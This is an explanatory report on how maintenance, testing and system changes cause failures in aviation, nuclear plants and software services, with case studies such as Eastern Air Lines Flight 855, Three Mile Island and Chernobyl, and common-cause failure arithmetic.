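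The manager was experienced, and so are most of the people who make such mistakes. Boyd and Stolzer could identify who had done the work in 280 maintenance-related accidents in private flying, and in 252 of them it was a certified mechanic. Working from memory seems fairly common. In a survey cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2002), one in ten respondents said they had complied with the manual but had not consulted it before starting the job.

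### Omissions and faulty reassembly

Installation errors are the most common type in several collections of maintenance errors. They made up 44% of the errors in British maintenance reports from 2005 to 2011, according to Jiang and colleagues. They were the most common type in the FAA review, at 20% of maintenance-related accidents. Goldman and colleagues could sort 290 of these errors further.

| Installation error | Number | Share |
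|---|---|---|
| Badly attached part, such as a loose bolt | 83 | 29% |
| Badly connected part, such as a crimped fuel line | 64 | 22% |
| Part left out | 63 | 22% |
| Wrong part | 49 | 17% |
| Part reversed or cross-connected | 29 | 10% |

Omissions are only about a fifth of the installation errors that led to private-flying accidents, even though they are the most common type in the Boeing and NASA collections of maintenance errors. One possible reason is that people easily recognise and report a missing part, while a slightly loose bolt may go unnoticed until it causes an accident.

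A mechanic can go wrong in more ways when reassembling a machine than when taking it apart. Five different washers and spacers come off a bolt in only one order, but they can go back on in 120 orders, 119 of them wrong. The mechanic can usually see the next part to remove, but has to remember the next part to install. A machine can also look finished when a seal is missing.

Hobbs argues that experienced mechanics rarely get routine jobs wrong through ignorance. More often they forget a step they meant to do later, or carry out a habitual action at the wrong moment. In one report he quotes, a worker fitted a locking pin to an aircraft's nose wheel as an extra precaution. A caterer then asked for help with another aircraft, and the worker forgot to remove the pin. The crew found after take-off that they couldn't raise the wheel, and had to return. Interruptions often trigger such lapses, which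 peak at around three or four in the morning.

In *General Aviation Maintenance Accidents*, Boquet, Detwiler and colleagues similarly found that slips and lapses in practised skills were the most frequent maintenance errors in American private flying between 1990 and 2000, followed by deliberate rule-breaking. Accidents were twice as likely to be fatal when an owner who maintained the aeroplane broke the rules.

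### Why later inspections miss these errors

Mechanics still find most aircraft defects by eye, and people see fine detail only within a few degrees of where they are looking. According to a curve Hobbs reproduces, an inspector has a roughly even chance of spotting a quarter-inch crack, and the chance reaches 90% only when the crack is nearly an inch long. Early inspections of a bad repair like the one on the Japan Airlines 747 may find no crack, because none has grown large enough to see.

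Faulty work may be visible, but an inspector looking for cracks and corrosion has little reason to compare a neat row of rivets with the original repair instructions. In other cases, a panel hides the error as soon as the job is finished. A signature in the records also gives the next person a reason to assume that the work is sound. Repeating an inspection therefore helps less than it would if each inspection were independent. Six independent inspections, each with a 30% chance of finding a fault, would all miss it about 12% of the time, but if all six inspectors looked for the same signs in the same places, that figure could be close to 70%.

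### Evidence for the defences

An independent inspection, in which a second qualified person checks the work before the aircraft flies, is less reliable when the inspector and the mechanic are prone to the same mistake. If a mechanic makes a mistake in one job in 1,000 and the inspector misses one mistake in ten, only one job in 10,000 leaves the hangar with a fault, provided the two failures are unrelated. At Air Midwest, however, the inspector who signed off the elevator cables was also training the mechanic, who had never done the job before. Both had misread the manual and thought they could skip most of the procedure. The inspector moved the elevator by hand and judged its travel acceptable, although its downward travel was badly restricted.

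There is little direct evidence of how many errors independent inspection prevents. Accident records contain the mistakes that inspectors missed but not the ones they caught, and often omit basic details. In the FAA review, reports on only 34 of the 295 installation accidents stated whether the mechanic was certified. The case for a second inspection rests mainly on the arithmetic, and is strongest when the inspector comes to the job fresh and works from the manual.

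A functional check tests whether the system works after the job. Five weeks after the Air Midwest crash, the manufacturer added one to its procedure. One person moves the controls through their full range while another measures the elevator's movement at the tail. This would very probably have exposed the fault, because it relies on measurement instead of feel. Pressurising the British Airways jet on the ground would probably have exposed the narrow bolts too. But functional checks can find only faults that show up at once. The Japan Airlines dome in effect passed a pressure test on each of its 12,000 flights. In a study of helicopters that Khan and colleagues summarise, about 31% of maintenance-related accidents happened within ten flying hours of the error, so most of the faults went at least that long without causing an accident.

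Designers can also make some errors impossible, for example by shaping two plugs so that neither fits the other's socket. This works even when everyone is tired. In the FAA review, though, reversed and wrong parts account for only 78 accidents, about 5% of those related to maintenance. Adding every faulty connection raises the total to just under 10%. Better design could prevent some of the worst errors, but it can do much less about forgotten steps, such as tightening a bolt.

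Error reporting works more slowly, by finding weak procedures before they cause an accident, and it depends on what managers do with the reports. Eastern Air Lines had 12 incidents with the same type of engine part, and blamed its mechanics each time, before three engines lost oil on Flight 855 in 1983. Airlines have since adopted methods such as the Maintenance Error Decision Aid, in which investigators ask what made an error likely and then change the procedure or the working conditions. Boyd and Stolzer write that this has reduced errors at airline workshops, and suggest that private flying might benefit too. The effect is hard to measure because a good scheme encourages people to report errors they would once have kept quiet about, so reports can rise as safety improves.

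The best comparison of this kind is between Europe, where regulators made training in how errors happen compulsory, and the United States, where the FAA did not. Khan and colleagues cite a study in which mechanical incidents fell from 33% of all incidents in Europe in 1991–1998 to 22% in 2000–2006, while the American percentage rose. The American figures make this stronger evidence than a before-and-after study of Europe alone. But these are shares of incidents, so a rise in other kinds of incident in Europe could explain part of the fall, and some mechanical incidents have nothing to do with maintenance.

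## Nuclear plant events during outages, testing and maintenance

Most of a nuclear power station's safeguards are standby safeguards, which sit idle while the reactor runs normally, whereas a badly fitted aircraft windscreen comes under strain on the next flight.

A reactor needs these safeguards because it still produces heat after it shuts down. Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying, which releases heat at about 6% of full power at first and roughly 0.5% a day later. In a large reactor, 0.5% is enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. If the normal pumps stop, emergency feedwater pumps supply the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. If the reactor leaks, emergency core cooling injects more water. If the grid fails, diesel generators power the pumps. Plants have at least two copies of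 most of these systems, so that one can fail or be under repair.

Operators regularly start standby machines to check that they work. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2009 *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers*, a consensus of specialists from its member countries, describes errors in maintenance and periodic testing as significant contributors to plant events. According to the paper, tests after the work may not reveal these errors, which can then stay hidden until somebody needs the system.

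### Risk while the reactor is shut down

American reactors stop to refuel every 18 to 24 months. Operators save work that they can't do while the reactor is running for these outages, and bring in contractors to overhaul equipment and install modifications. This work can take several safeguards out of service at once, while the fuel still needs cooling. For some jobs, operators lower the water level in the reactor, which leaves less time before the water boils if cooling stops.

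At the Vogtle plant in Georgia in March 1990, a truck hit a support in the switchyard and cut off outside power to a reactor that was already shut down. One of the reactor's two diesel generators had been taken apart for maintenance, and the other started and then stopped. The reactor had no cooling for 36 minutes, and its water warmed from 32°C to 58°C before operators got the second generator running. The collision and the second generator's failure would have mattered much less if the first generator had been available.

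In two French risk assessments published in 1990, shutdown accounted for about a third of the estimated risk of core damage in the country's 900-megawatt reactors and more than half in its 1,300-megawatt reactors. If a reactor is shut down for a fifth of the year and half its annual risk falls in that time, an hour of shutdown is four times as risky as an hour at power. Estimates of shutdown risk depend heavily on how quickly analysts expect operators to restore cooling. As with the aviation figures, the share also rises when other risks fall, in this case when a plant becomes safer at power.

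Operators can make outages shorter and less crowded by doing more maintenance while the reactor runs. In *Nuclear Maintenance*, an article for the American campaign group the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2015) writes that US reactors produced 55–60% of their maximum output in the mid-1980s and about 90% in the decade before 2015. He attributes part of the increase to doing more maintenance while reactors run. However, a diesel generator that has been taken apart for maintenance can't supply backup power if the grid fails while the reactor is running.

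### A safeguard left disabled: Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the normal feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, apparently because workers had been trying to clear a blockage in the water-treatment system. The emergency feedwater pumps started within seconds, but a closed valve on each of their two lines kept water from reaching the steam generators. The plant's licence prohibited it from running with those valves closed. Workers had closed them for a test two days earlier, and probably nobody had reopened them, although investigators never established this.

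Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed. The President's Commission that investigated the accident heard that a maintenance tag had covered one of the lights. Nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They found the closed valves and opened them after eight minutes. The commission also found that nobody systematically checked valve positions when shifts changed.

The delay probably made little difference to the partial meltdown that followed. A relief valve that had opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor stuck open and let cooling water escape for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group, writes in *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* that the accident would have stayed minor if the relief valve had closed, if the operators had noticed the leak and closed a backup valve, or if they had left the emergency injection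 pumps running.

The stuck valve was an equipment failure, and the operators had little help in recognising it. A valve had stuck in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but that reactor was at only 9% power and somebody closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. The President's Commission found that the reactor's manufacturer and the regulator had disregarded warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an event. At Three Mile Island, the pipe below the relief valve had been well above 130°F, the temperature at which the plant's procedures required operators to close the backup valve, but they had left it open.

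The test therefore probably disabled a safeguard, and other maintenance work probably started the accident, but the damage came mainly from the stuck valve and the response to it. The two closed valves could have been decisive in an accident where the reactor needed emergency feedwater more urgently.

### Work that starts the accident: Browns Ferry

In March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing gaps around cables that ran through a reactor building wall while two reactors were at full power. The building's walls have to be nearly airtight so that any radioactive leak stays inside. The workers checked for air leaks by holding a lit candle near the gap and watching the flame. A draught pulled the flame into the foam they were using as a seal, and the foam caught fire.

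The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Unit 1 lost its emergency core cooling systems. Operators kept its fuel covered with water from pumps normally used for other purposes, and neither core was damaged.

The leak check alone started the fire. Candles had started small fires in the seals before, but staff had kept using them. The plant's design and the staff's response affected how far the fire spread and how much it disabled. The seal was flammable, and the cables for safeguards meant to back each other up ran close together, so one fire could disable several safeguards. Staff also hesitated to use water on an electrical fire, and put it out fairly quickly once they did. An electrical fault in the same place could have done similar damage without the leak check. In 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with fire rules that covered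 both the work and plant design, including a requirement for more separation or protection for such cables.

### A test with protections switched off: Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 happened during a test of a safeguard. If the plant lost outside power, its cooling pumps would need electricity until the diesel generators were ready. According to *Sequence of Events*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, operators used a routine maintenance shutdown to test whether the turbine could supply this electricity as it slowed down. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that a similar test the year before had failed because the voltage fell too quickly. The 1986 plan was to run the reactor at about 30% power, isolate the emergency core cooling so that it wouldn't start by accident, and then cut off steam to the turbine.

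On the night, power fell far below the planned level. The operators could raise it only to about 6% of full power, and they had to withdraw most of the control rods to do so. This type of reactor was unstable at low power, because more steam in the core increased the power, which produced more steam. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite tips of the control rods entered the core first and pushed out water. That increased the power further, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

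The first international report on the Chernobyl accident mostly blamed the operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1992 update, *The Chernobyl Accident*, withdrew many of these accusations. It agreed with a Soviet commission that switching off the emergency cooling had not helped start the accident. It also argued that power rose as the pumps connected to the turbine slowed down, and that this was "at least in part the cause of the accident". Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, disputed this in *Nuclear Engineering International*, writing that water flow fell by only 10% over 36 seconds.

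A summary by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) also lists disabled automatic shutdown systems among the causes. They might have shut the reactor down earlier if they had been working. But an earlier shutdown would have used the same control rods, so it might not have been safe either.

The accident counts as caused by an intervention, because without the test the operators would probably have shut the reactor down for maintenance as planned. The test did harm mainly by keeping an unstable reactor at low power, and the disconnected cooling mattered much less. According to the World Nuclear Association, the operators had not been told that the test could make the reactor explode. Most other reactor designs would probably have survived the same mistakes, so the design is at least as much to blame as the test.

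### Errors in 37 American events

Accidents this severe are too rare to show how often maintenance contributes. The NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002) examined less serious events at American plants, nearly all from 1992 to 1997. Analysts at a national laboratory in Idaho began with 48 events in which the estimated probability of core damage was about one in 100,000 or higher. They dropped 11 in which human error played no part. Operating crews brought all 37 remaining events under control.

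The analysts found 270 human errors. Fifty were active errors, which started the event or happened during the response. The other 220 were latent errors, which people had made earlier but which had no effect until the event.

| Type of error | Latent | Active | Share of all errors | Share of events affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 31 | 41 | 27% | 54% |
| Design and design changes | 67 | 3 | 26% | 81% |
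| Maintenance | 54 | 4 | 21% | 76% |
| Failure to act on known problems | 33 | 0 | 12% | 41% |
| Procedures | 25 | 1 | 10% | 38% |
| Management and supervision | 10 | 1 | 4% | 30% |

Latent errors outnumbered active ones by more than four to one, but only a quarter of the latent errors were maintenance errors. The rest include flawed designs, poor supervision and ignored warnings. The 76% figure is not the share of events that maintenance caused, because the events averaged seven errors each, so most had several contributing causes. The 58 maintenance errors include poor preventive maintenance and six cases of inadequate testing after the work, so not all of them are faults that workers introduced.

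The analysts could calculate the change in risk for only 23 events. In 19 of these, they attributed the whole increase to human error. This probably overstates the human contribution, because they attributed a component's failure entirely to human error even if, for example, poor maintenance had only made it more likely. The other 14 events fell outside their risk models, which covered little besides full-power operation. The numerical results are therefore a poor guide to risk during outages.

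The most serious of the 23 events was at Wolf Creek in Kansas in 1996, where the estimated chance of core damage was about 1 in 200. A badly packed pump, a flawed design for keeping ice out of the cooling water, and the plant's failure to respond to industry warnings all contributed. In another event, at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania in 1993, a maintenance crew working during an outage accidentally applied 125 volts in the switchyard. This opened ten circuit breakers, and Unit 1 lost its electrical load. The analysts estimated the chance of core damage at about 6 in 100,000.

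### International event reports

*Analysis of human errors in nuclear power plant event reports* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) covers 190 reports from Chinese plants between 2007 and 2020. It found latent errors in 92% of events and active errors in 53%, so at least 45% of events had both. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the American four-to-one ratio, which counts errors rather than events. The Chinese latent errors also include problems in organisation and supervision, so 92% is not the share of events that maintenance caused.

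Events with latent errors became less common as plants aged, and the first five years were the riskiest. Operators may have been finding and fixing construction mistakes during those years, similar to the early part of the bathtub curve, when defective machines fail and are removed. Staff were also gaining experience, so we can't tell from this pattern how much of the improvement came from testing and repair.

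Zhang and Zhao (2005), in *Statistics and Analysis of WANO Human Factor Events*, reviewed 940 reports that plants had sent to the World Association of Nuclear Operators between 1993 and 2002. Human error played a part in 551 of them. The main cause was errors in testing, maintenance and calibration that could later make a system fail. Errors were also relatively likely while a reactor was shutting down or starting up, and every outage involves both in addition to the work itself.

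NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) covers 246 more recent events. Human performance was an issue in 153 of them, or 62%, and maintenance staff were involved in those 153 more often than any other group. Poor maintenance practices appeared in 22 reports and problems with the planned maintenance programme in 43. The two categories can overlap, so together they cover between 43 and 65 events, or 17–26% of the total. These include events where maintenance was missing as well as events where it did harm.

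The report also counts 63 events with problems in design or modification. In one case, a change to the electronic controls of some relief valves interfered with the valves' safe operation several times over a few years. The valves were of the same general type as the one that stuck at Three Mile Island. The NEA and IAEA advise particular care with modifications, even those meant to improve safety.

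Countries choose which events to submit and are supposed to pick those with lessons for others. The NEA and IAEA therefore warn that the number of reported events is not a statistical measure of safety. For example, reports about diesel generators increased in 2015, after the 2011 Fukushima accident had drawn attention to emergency power.

### The case for testing, and rules on maintenance risk

The nuclear industry's main reply is that periodic tests find faults which would otherwise stay hidden until an emergency. NEA and IAEA write that tests often reveal problems with diesel generators. In one of the American events, at Seabrook in New Hampshire in 1996, workers had fitted a seal in an emergency feedwater pump in a non-standard way, and the pump gave off sparks during a routine test. Maintenance had introduced the fault, but without the test it might have remained until operators needed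 the pump to cool the reactor.

Regulators also try to limit the risk of the work itself. Under the American Maintenance Rule, which took effect in 1996, operators must monitor how well their maintenance works and balance the failures it prevents against the time equipment spends out of service. Since November 2000, they have also had to assess and manage the added risk before any maintenance or testing, whether the reactor is running or shut down. Previously, they were only advised to assess it. Planners typically enter the equipment that will be out of service into a computer model, which estimates the chance of core damage. If two jobs are too risky together, planners can schedule them for different weeks.

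The assessment is based on a plan that workers don't always follow. Lochbaum describes a job at Wolf Creek in January 2015 that was supposed to disable one of the plant's two emergency cooling systems for a few hours. Operators closed the wrong valves and disabled both. A month earlier, at Monticello in Minnesota, a worker testing one diesel generator had adjusted the speed control on the other, which left neither able to respond properly to an emergency. In both cases, an assessment that assumed one system would remain available would have badly understated the risk. But Lochbaum chose his examples to make a point, and they don't show how often such mistakes happen or how many failures the same maintenance prevented.

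He also objects that a plant's licence allows a generator to be out of service for the same number of days at any time of year. In northern Alabama, tornadoes are much more common in spring. A tornado cut off outside power to Browns Ferry in April 2011, while one of the plant's eight diesel generators was out for maintenance. The other seven started, so the plant still had emergency power. A risk assessment before the work can take the season into account, and moving such jobs to a month with fewer tornadoes would seem an easy improvement.

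### Longer test intervals

Some tests have turned out to be too frequent. In 1984, the NRC asked operators to run fewer tests that started cold diesel generators at full speed, because these starts wore out the engines. In the second half of the 1980s, it began to let plants check many of their automatic shutdown sensors every three months instead of every month. During such a check, a single false signal from another sensor could shut down the reactor. From 1995, plants with good results could test the whole containment building for leaks once every ten years instead of three times, and the NRC later allowed 15 years between tests. It expected very little extra risk, because separate tests of hatches and pipe openings find most leaks.

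Unplanned shutdowns at American plants became much rarer over the same period, and output rose. Less testing probably helped, but plants also improved their training and equipment, so its contribution can't be separated out from these trends. The trends are also little guide to the reliability of standby safeguards, because a hidden fault in a standby pump doesn't affect output. Since the late 2000s, the NRC has let operators set many of their own test intervals if they assess the risk first and monitor the equipment afterwards.

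The test results themselves are more informative. Suppose that one in 200 monthly tests of a pump finds a fault, and the operator switches to testing every three months. If faults develop while the pump is idle, about three in 200 tests should now find one, and each fault will have been there three times as long on average. If the strain of starting the pump causes the faults, the rate should stay at about one in 200 tests, and the pump will have only a third as many faults each year. A rise to three in 200 would be a reason to return to monthly tests, while an unchanged rate would be a reason to keep the longer interval. At these rates, a single pump would take decades to give a clear answer, so operators would need to pool results from many similar pumps.

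## When one maintenance error disables every backup

Backup copies of a safeguard work well when they fail for unrelated reasons. In a common-cause failure, several copies fail for the same reason, such as a flood that reaches every pump in a basement. Maintenance often causes such failures because even copies in separate buildings usually share the same mechanics, instructions, spare parts and settings.

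A mechanic who has just made a mistake on one pump is more likely than usual to repeat it on the next. *Human Errors Related to Maintenance and Modifications* (Laakso, Pyy and Reiman, 1998), a study for Finland's nuclear regulator, attributes this to a lack of immediate feedback. People seldom repeat an error if they see its effects at once, but if nothing seems wrong, they may learn the wrong method and keep using it. The wrong grease, for example, may stiffen a valve only after the valve has passed its test.

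### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%. But if 10% of each pump's failures have causes that disable both pumps, both are unavailable 0.1% of the time for shared reasons, plus 0.9% of 0.9%, or about 0.008%, by coincidence. The total is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the figure for independent failures.

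Engineers call this the beta-factor model, where β is the shared fraction of each copy's failures. If there are n copies and each has unavailability q, the share of time in which none works is

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

A third pump would cut the figure to 0.0001% if failures were independent, but with β at 10% it stays at about 0.1%. With two pumps, halving each pump's independent failures reduces the total by only 6%, while halving the shared failures reduces it by 46%.

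The model assumes that a shared cause disables every copy. A mechanic may set only two of four copies wrongly, so the model can overstate the chance of losing all four. β depends on how people maintain the pumps, so it is not a fixed property of a pump, and shared failures are too rare for a single plant to measure it well. β can also rise as a plant gets safer. If the plant halves its independent failures and its shared failures stay the same, β goes from 10% to 18%.

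### Eastern Air Lines Flight 855

On 5 May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 carrying 172 people left Miami for Nassau with oil leaking from all three engines. The NTSB's accident report, *Eastern Air Lines, Inc., Lockheed L-1011, N334EA, Miami International Airport* (1984), traces the leaks to an inspection meant to prevent engine failures.

Each engine had a chip detector, a magnetic plug that collects metal particles from the oil as an early warning that something inside is breaking up. Eastern used to check these plugs about every 90 flying hours. In September 1981, after several engine failures, the manufacturer recommended a check every 25 hours. Eastern began checking them about every 22 hours, which gave its mechanics roughly four times as many chances to refit a plug wrongly.

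Two ring-shaped seals on each plug keep the oil in. The plug pushes open a valve as it enters the engine, so an engine with an unsealed plug leaks much faster than one with no plug.

Mechanics usually collected the plugs from a cabinet in the foreman's office, with the seals already on. At about 1:30 that morning the cabinet was empty, so one mechanic went to the stock room, which he had never done for this job, and drew three plugs that had no seals. They came in sealed packets with "serviceable" tags, and he and a colleague assumed the plugs were ready to fit. He fitted the plugs on the two wing engines, working by feel, and his colleague fitted the one on the tail engine. The work card required new seals every time, but the general foreman knew of nobody who routinely fitted them.

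The mechanics then turned each engine on its starter for about ten seconds and saw no leak. In flight, the wing engines each lost about 15 quarts (14 litres) in roughly 35 minutes. Even at that rate, only about 70 millilitres would escape in ten seconds, and an engine on its starter probably leaks more slowly.

During the descent to Nassau, a warning light indicated low oil pressure in the tail engine. The captain shut it down and turned back to Miami. The gauges then showed no oil in any engine, but the crew suspected a gauge fault because they thought the chance of all three running out of oil was "almost nil". Both wing engines then stopped, and the aircraft glided for about five minutes before the crew restarted the tail engine at 4,000 feet. They landed without injuries.

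The crew would have been right to suspect the gauges if the engine failures had been independent. Eastern had 12 earlier incidents in over 100,000 plug changes, or about one in 8,000. At that rate, three independent mistakes on one aircraft would happen about once in 500 billion checks. If mechanics made ten times as many mistakes as the incidents suggest, the rate would still be only about one in 500 million. Three mistakes on one aircraft actually happened within about 35,000 checks.

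None of the earlier incidents stopped more than one engine, and eight of them came after Eastern rewrote the work card in December 1981. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984), a letter to the FAA, criticises the agency for treating the incidents as unconnected lapses by individual mechanics. If the same people service every engine in the same way, an error that disables one could also disable the others.

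Three other American airlines checked the same type of engine at least every 25 hours, and two of them had never had to shut one down because of a chip detector, so frequent inspection alone doesn't explain the accident. Hobbs notes that other airlines left the seals in place unless they were worn. Eastern's written procedure required new seals each time, but its mechanics relied on someone else to fit them. After the accident, Eastern supplied the seals in a separate packet with each plug and required the engine to be turned with the starter for at least 30 seconds. It had no more shutdowns from this cause in the ten months before the accident report.

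### Shared errors at two Finnish nuclear plants

More systematic evidence comes from Olkiluoto and Loviisa, two Finnish plants with two reactors each. Laakso and colleagues read about 4,400 repair orders from Olkiluoto and discussed doubtful cases with the maintenance foremen. *Systematic Analysis and Prevention of Human Originated Common Cause Failures* (Laakso, 2006) adds a similar study of Loviisa. In both studies, the researchers looked for "multiple errors", in which people repeated the same mistake on parallel equipment. Some of these errors disabled the equipment, while others left milder defects that could have worsened.

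| | Olkiluoto, 1992–1994 | Loviisa, 1995–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair orders | About 4,400 | 14,091 |
| Single errors | 206 | 149 |
| Multiple-error cases | 14 | 34 |
| Cases that disabled equipment | 8 | 11 |
| Cases that began with a modification | 7 | 14 |
| Cases that began in an outage | 11 | 26 |
| Outage cases that lasted into power operation | 6 | 14 |
| Cases found by periodic tests | 3 or 4 | 2 |

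Modifications, such as new valve motors or instruments, led to 21 of the 48 cases (44%), more than either repairs or preventive maintenance. The plants made thousands of modifications in these years, so most did not lead to such cases. Instruments and electrical equipment accounted for 42 of the cases, partly because plants have many instruments.

More than half of the multiple errors made during outages were still there when the reactor returned to power. Some lasted much longer. Two temperature sensors at Loviisa were cross-connected for nearly two and a half years after a repair in April 1993.

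Staff at Loviisa discovered most of their cases through alarms (10), when they tried to use the equipment (9) or by chance (8). Periodic tests found very few. This may be partly because the studies covered the whole plant and only 23 of the 48 cases were in safety systems, which presumably get the most testing. At Olkiluoto, periodic tests revealed more multiple errors than they caused, so Laakso and colleagues concluded that their data did not support testing less.

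The two plants' counts are not directly comparable because the analysts read every repair order at Olkiluoto, but at Loviisa only those whose codes suggested human error. About two-thirds of the orders they read at Loviisa did involve an error, but this doesn't show how many errors the codes missed. At Olkiluoto, about 45% of the orders that involved human error had codes that pointed to neither personnel nor installation. Loviisa had 34 cases and Olkiluoto 14, but Loviisa had fewer per 1,000 repair orders, with 2.4 against 3.2. Most of the difference in case counts comes from milder defects, with 23 at Loviisa and 6 at Olkiluoto. The numbers of disabling cases were much closer, at 11 and 8.

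Neither study calculated how much these errors increased the risk of an accident. Laakso and colleagues also found shared failures caused by ageing and too little preventive maintenance, including many that had first looked like wrong settings. They concluded that the plants would be much less safe without maintenance.

### Defences and their costs

The Finnish cases most strongly support testing finished work under real conditions. In four of the 11 disabling cases at Loviisa, mechanics had set valve motors while the plant was cold, and the valves leaked or failed to close properly once it was hot. A hot test during start-up would probably have exposed all four. Laakso judged that a better installation check or test after the work could have caught about 26 of Loviisa's 34 cases, although the right check is easier to name in hindsight. Hot tests can lengthen a start-up and add wear, and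 a test at full power may disturb the reactor.

Staggered work means servicing one copy and running it for a while before servicing the next, which gives staff a chance to discover a mistake before they repeat it. Staggering routine tests also exposes shared faults sooner. If staff test two redundant pumps together on the first of each month, a shared fault lasts about 15 days on average before anyone finds it. Testing the pumps alternately, two weeks apart, cuts this to about a week, provided a fault in one pump prompts an immediate check of the other.

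One of the Finnish plants has moved work on parallel equipment to different weeks. This creates more separate jobs, and the plant has less backup during each one. In the two-pump example, the chance that neither pump works rises from 0.11% to 1% while one is out for maintenance, so a day of work carries as much risk as nine ordinary days. Working on both pumps at once leaves no working pump, which makes sense only when the plant doesn't need them. Olkiluoto has four copies of its main safety systems, so it can more easily spare one.

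Staggering maintenance also depends on the fault showing up and on someone reporting it. At least four disabling errors occurred at both reactors of the same plant. Updating computers at different times might also have contained the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to millions of them in July 2024.

Using different crews protects against one person's habits and slips, but not against a bad manual or a misleading label. At Eastern, two mechanics made the same mistake because both trusted the same tag. Two AI reviewers built on similar models may likewise miss the same errors. Separate crews also require more qualified people, each of whom gets less practice at the job.

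In the United States, the FAA's rules for extended operations, which apply to twin-engine airliners on long overwater flights, generally forbid airlines to do the same work on both engines in one visit if a mistake could disable them. If the airline can't avoid doing so, a different technician must work on each engine, or a second qualified person must directly supervise a single technician. Someone must then test the work.

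Separate visits would probably have left Flight 855 with two good engines. The exception would have helped less, because a third mechanic would have drawn the same plugs from the same stock room, and only the final test could have caught the error. But separate visits would have been expensive because inspections were so frequent. To check one engine per visit, Eastern would have had to triple the number of visits or let each engine run for about 66 hours between checks instead of 22.

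Diverse equipment, such as two pumps of different makes, reduces the risk of a shared design flaw or a bad batch of parts. But it also requires two sets of manuals, spares and skills, which mechanics can confuse. Mix-ups also happen without deliberate diversity. Workers at Olkiluoto mixed up pieces of several flow meters when reassembling them after cleaning, and Eastern's mechanics, who were used to plugs with seals, picked up plugs without them. Adding a second design to an existing plant also requires a modification, and modifications were the most common source of multiple errors in the Finnish studies.

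Suppose using two different makes of pump halves β to 5%, but the extra complexity raises each pump's unavailability from 1% to 1.5%. Both pumps are then unavailable together 0.095% of the time, slightly less than the original 0.108%. If each pump's unavailability rises to 2% instead, the joint figure is 0.136%, and two identical pumps would have been safer.

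## Software failures triggered by patches and configuration changes

Lehman (1980), who studied how large programs change over the years, wrote that software doesn't wear out or corrode and changes only when people change it. Repairing a worn pump returns it to its earlier condition, but fixing a bug (a mistake in the code) produces a program that has never run before.

A program that works can still fail when something in it or around it changes. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) gives examples from 32 internet services. One company's new storage code temporarily lost users' data. A change to another company's server settings made other computers flood its databases with queries. Elsewhere, a program failed on malformed data that it didn't check. Sometimes only the surroundings change, as when a leap day arrives or a security certificate expires. One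 company's overload protection went wrong because the company had added servers and network capacity without updating the limit in it.

Software is also prone to common-cause failure because all copies of a program contain the same bugs and often receive the same update at the same time.

### How many outages follow a change

Google's *Introduction*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system but gives no data. The closest published support for that figure is Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which covers thousands of internal outage reports from 2010 to 2017. New program versions triggered 37% of the outages and new configurations (settings) triggered 31%, for a total of 68%. Hardware triggered 2%. These percentages may exclude outages with rarer triggers, because the analysis lists only the eight most common triggers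 and their shares add up to 100%.

Two studies of Google's networks give similar figures. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) examines the company's reports on 103 large network failures. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes a later effort to prevent outages in the networks that connect servers within data centres.

| Source | Outages counted | Link to a change | Share |
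|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Thousands of internal reports, 2010–2017 | New program version or configuration was the trigger | 68% |
| Govindan and colleagues | 103 network failures over two years | Work was under way on the equipment that failed | About two-thirds |
| Liu and colleagues | Data-centre network outages since 2018 | Outage resulted from work on the network | At least 58% |
| Gunawi and colleagues | 242 public outages with a reported cause, 2009–2015 | Upgrade or configuration was among the causes | 33% |

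The last figure is lower than the others partly because outsiders often don't learn what caused an outage. Gunawi and colleagues found 597 outages, but 355 had no reported cause. Their percentages, 16% for upgrades and 10% for configuration, are shares of 340 cause labels, because one outage can have several labels. Of the 242 outages with a reported cause, 81 involved an upgrade (54) or configuration (34), including 7 that involved both. The share of all 597 would be 14% if none of the unexplained outages had these causes and 73% if all of them did. The public reports are therefore consistent with Google's 70% but don't confirm it.

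A failure that happens during maintenance or an update may have another cause. The average data-centre network that Liu and colleagues describe has a hardware repair every 35 minutes, so somebody is nearly always working on some part of it. Govindan and colleagues looked only for work on the part that failed, which makes coincidence less likely. But they counted each kind of failure once, because Google doesn't write a new report when an old failure recurs. If hardware failures recur more often than failures caused by bad updates, the share of failures they found during such work overstates the role of changes.

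Google's share of outages triggered by changes is probably high partly because the company has so much spare hardware that a broken disk rarely stops a service. The share also doesn't measure the risk of a single change. Google scheduled at least 58 pieces of work on its network in a typical week, and nearly all of them presumably went well.

Most of these figures are now about a decade old. The best-known outages of 2025 also followed changes, although they may not be representative. Google Cloud failed in June after a change to its usage rules, Microsoft's Azure in October after a mistaken configuration change, and Cloudflare in November after a change to a database and again in December after a change to settings. Across data centres in general, however, power failures were still the leading cause of significant outages in 2024, according to the Uptime Institute, which surveys their operators.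 It attributed 23% of these outages to computing and network problems.

### The change and the bug it exposes

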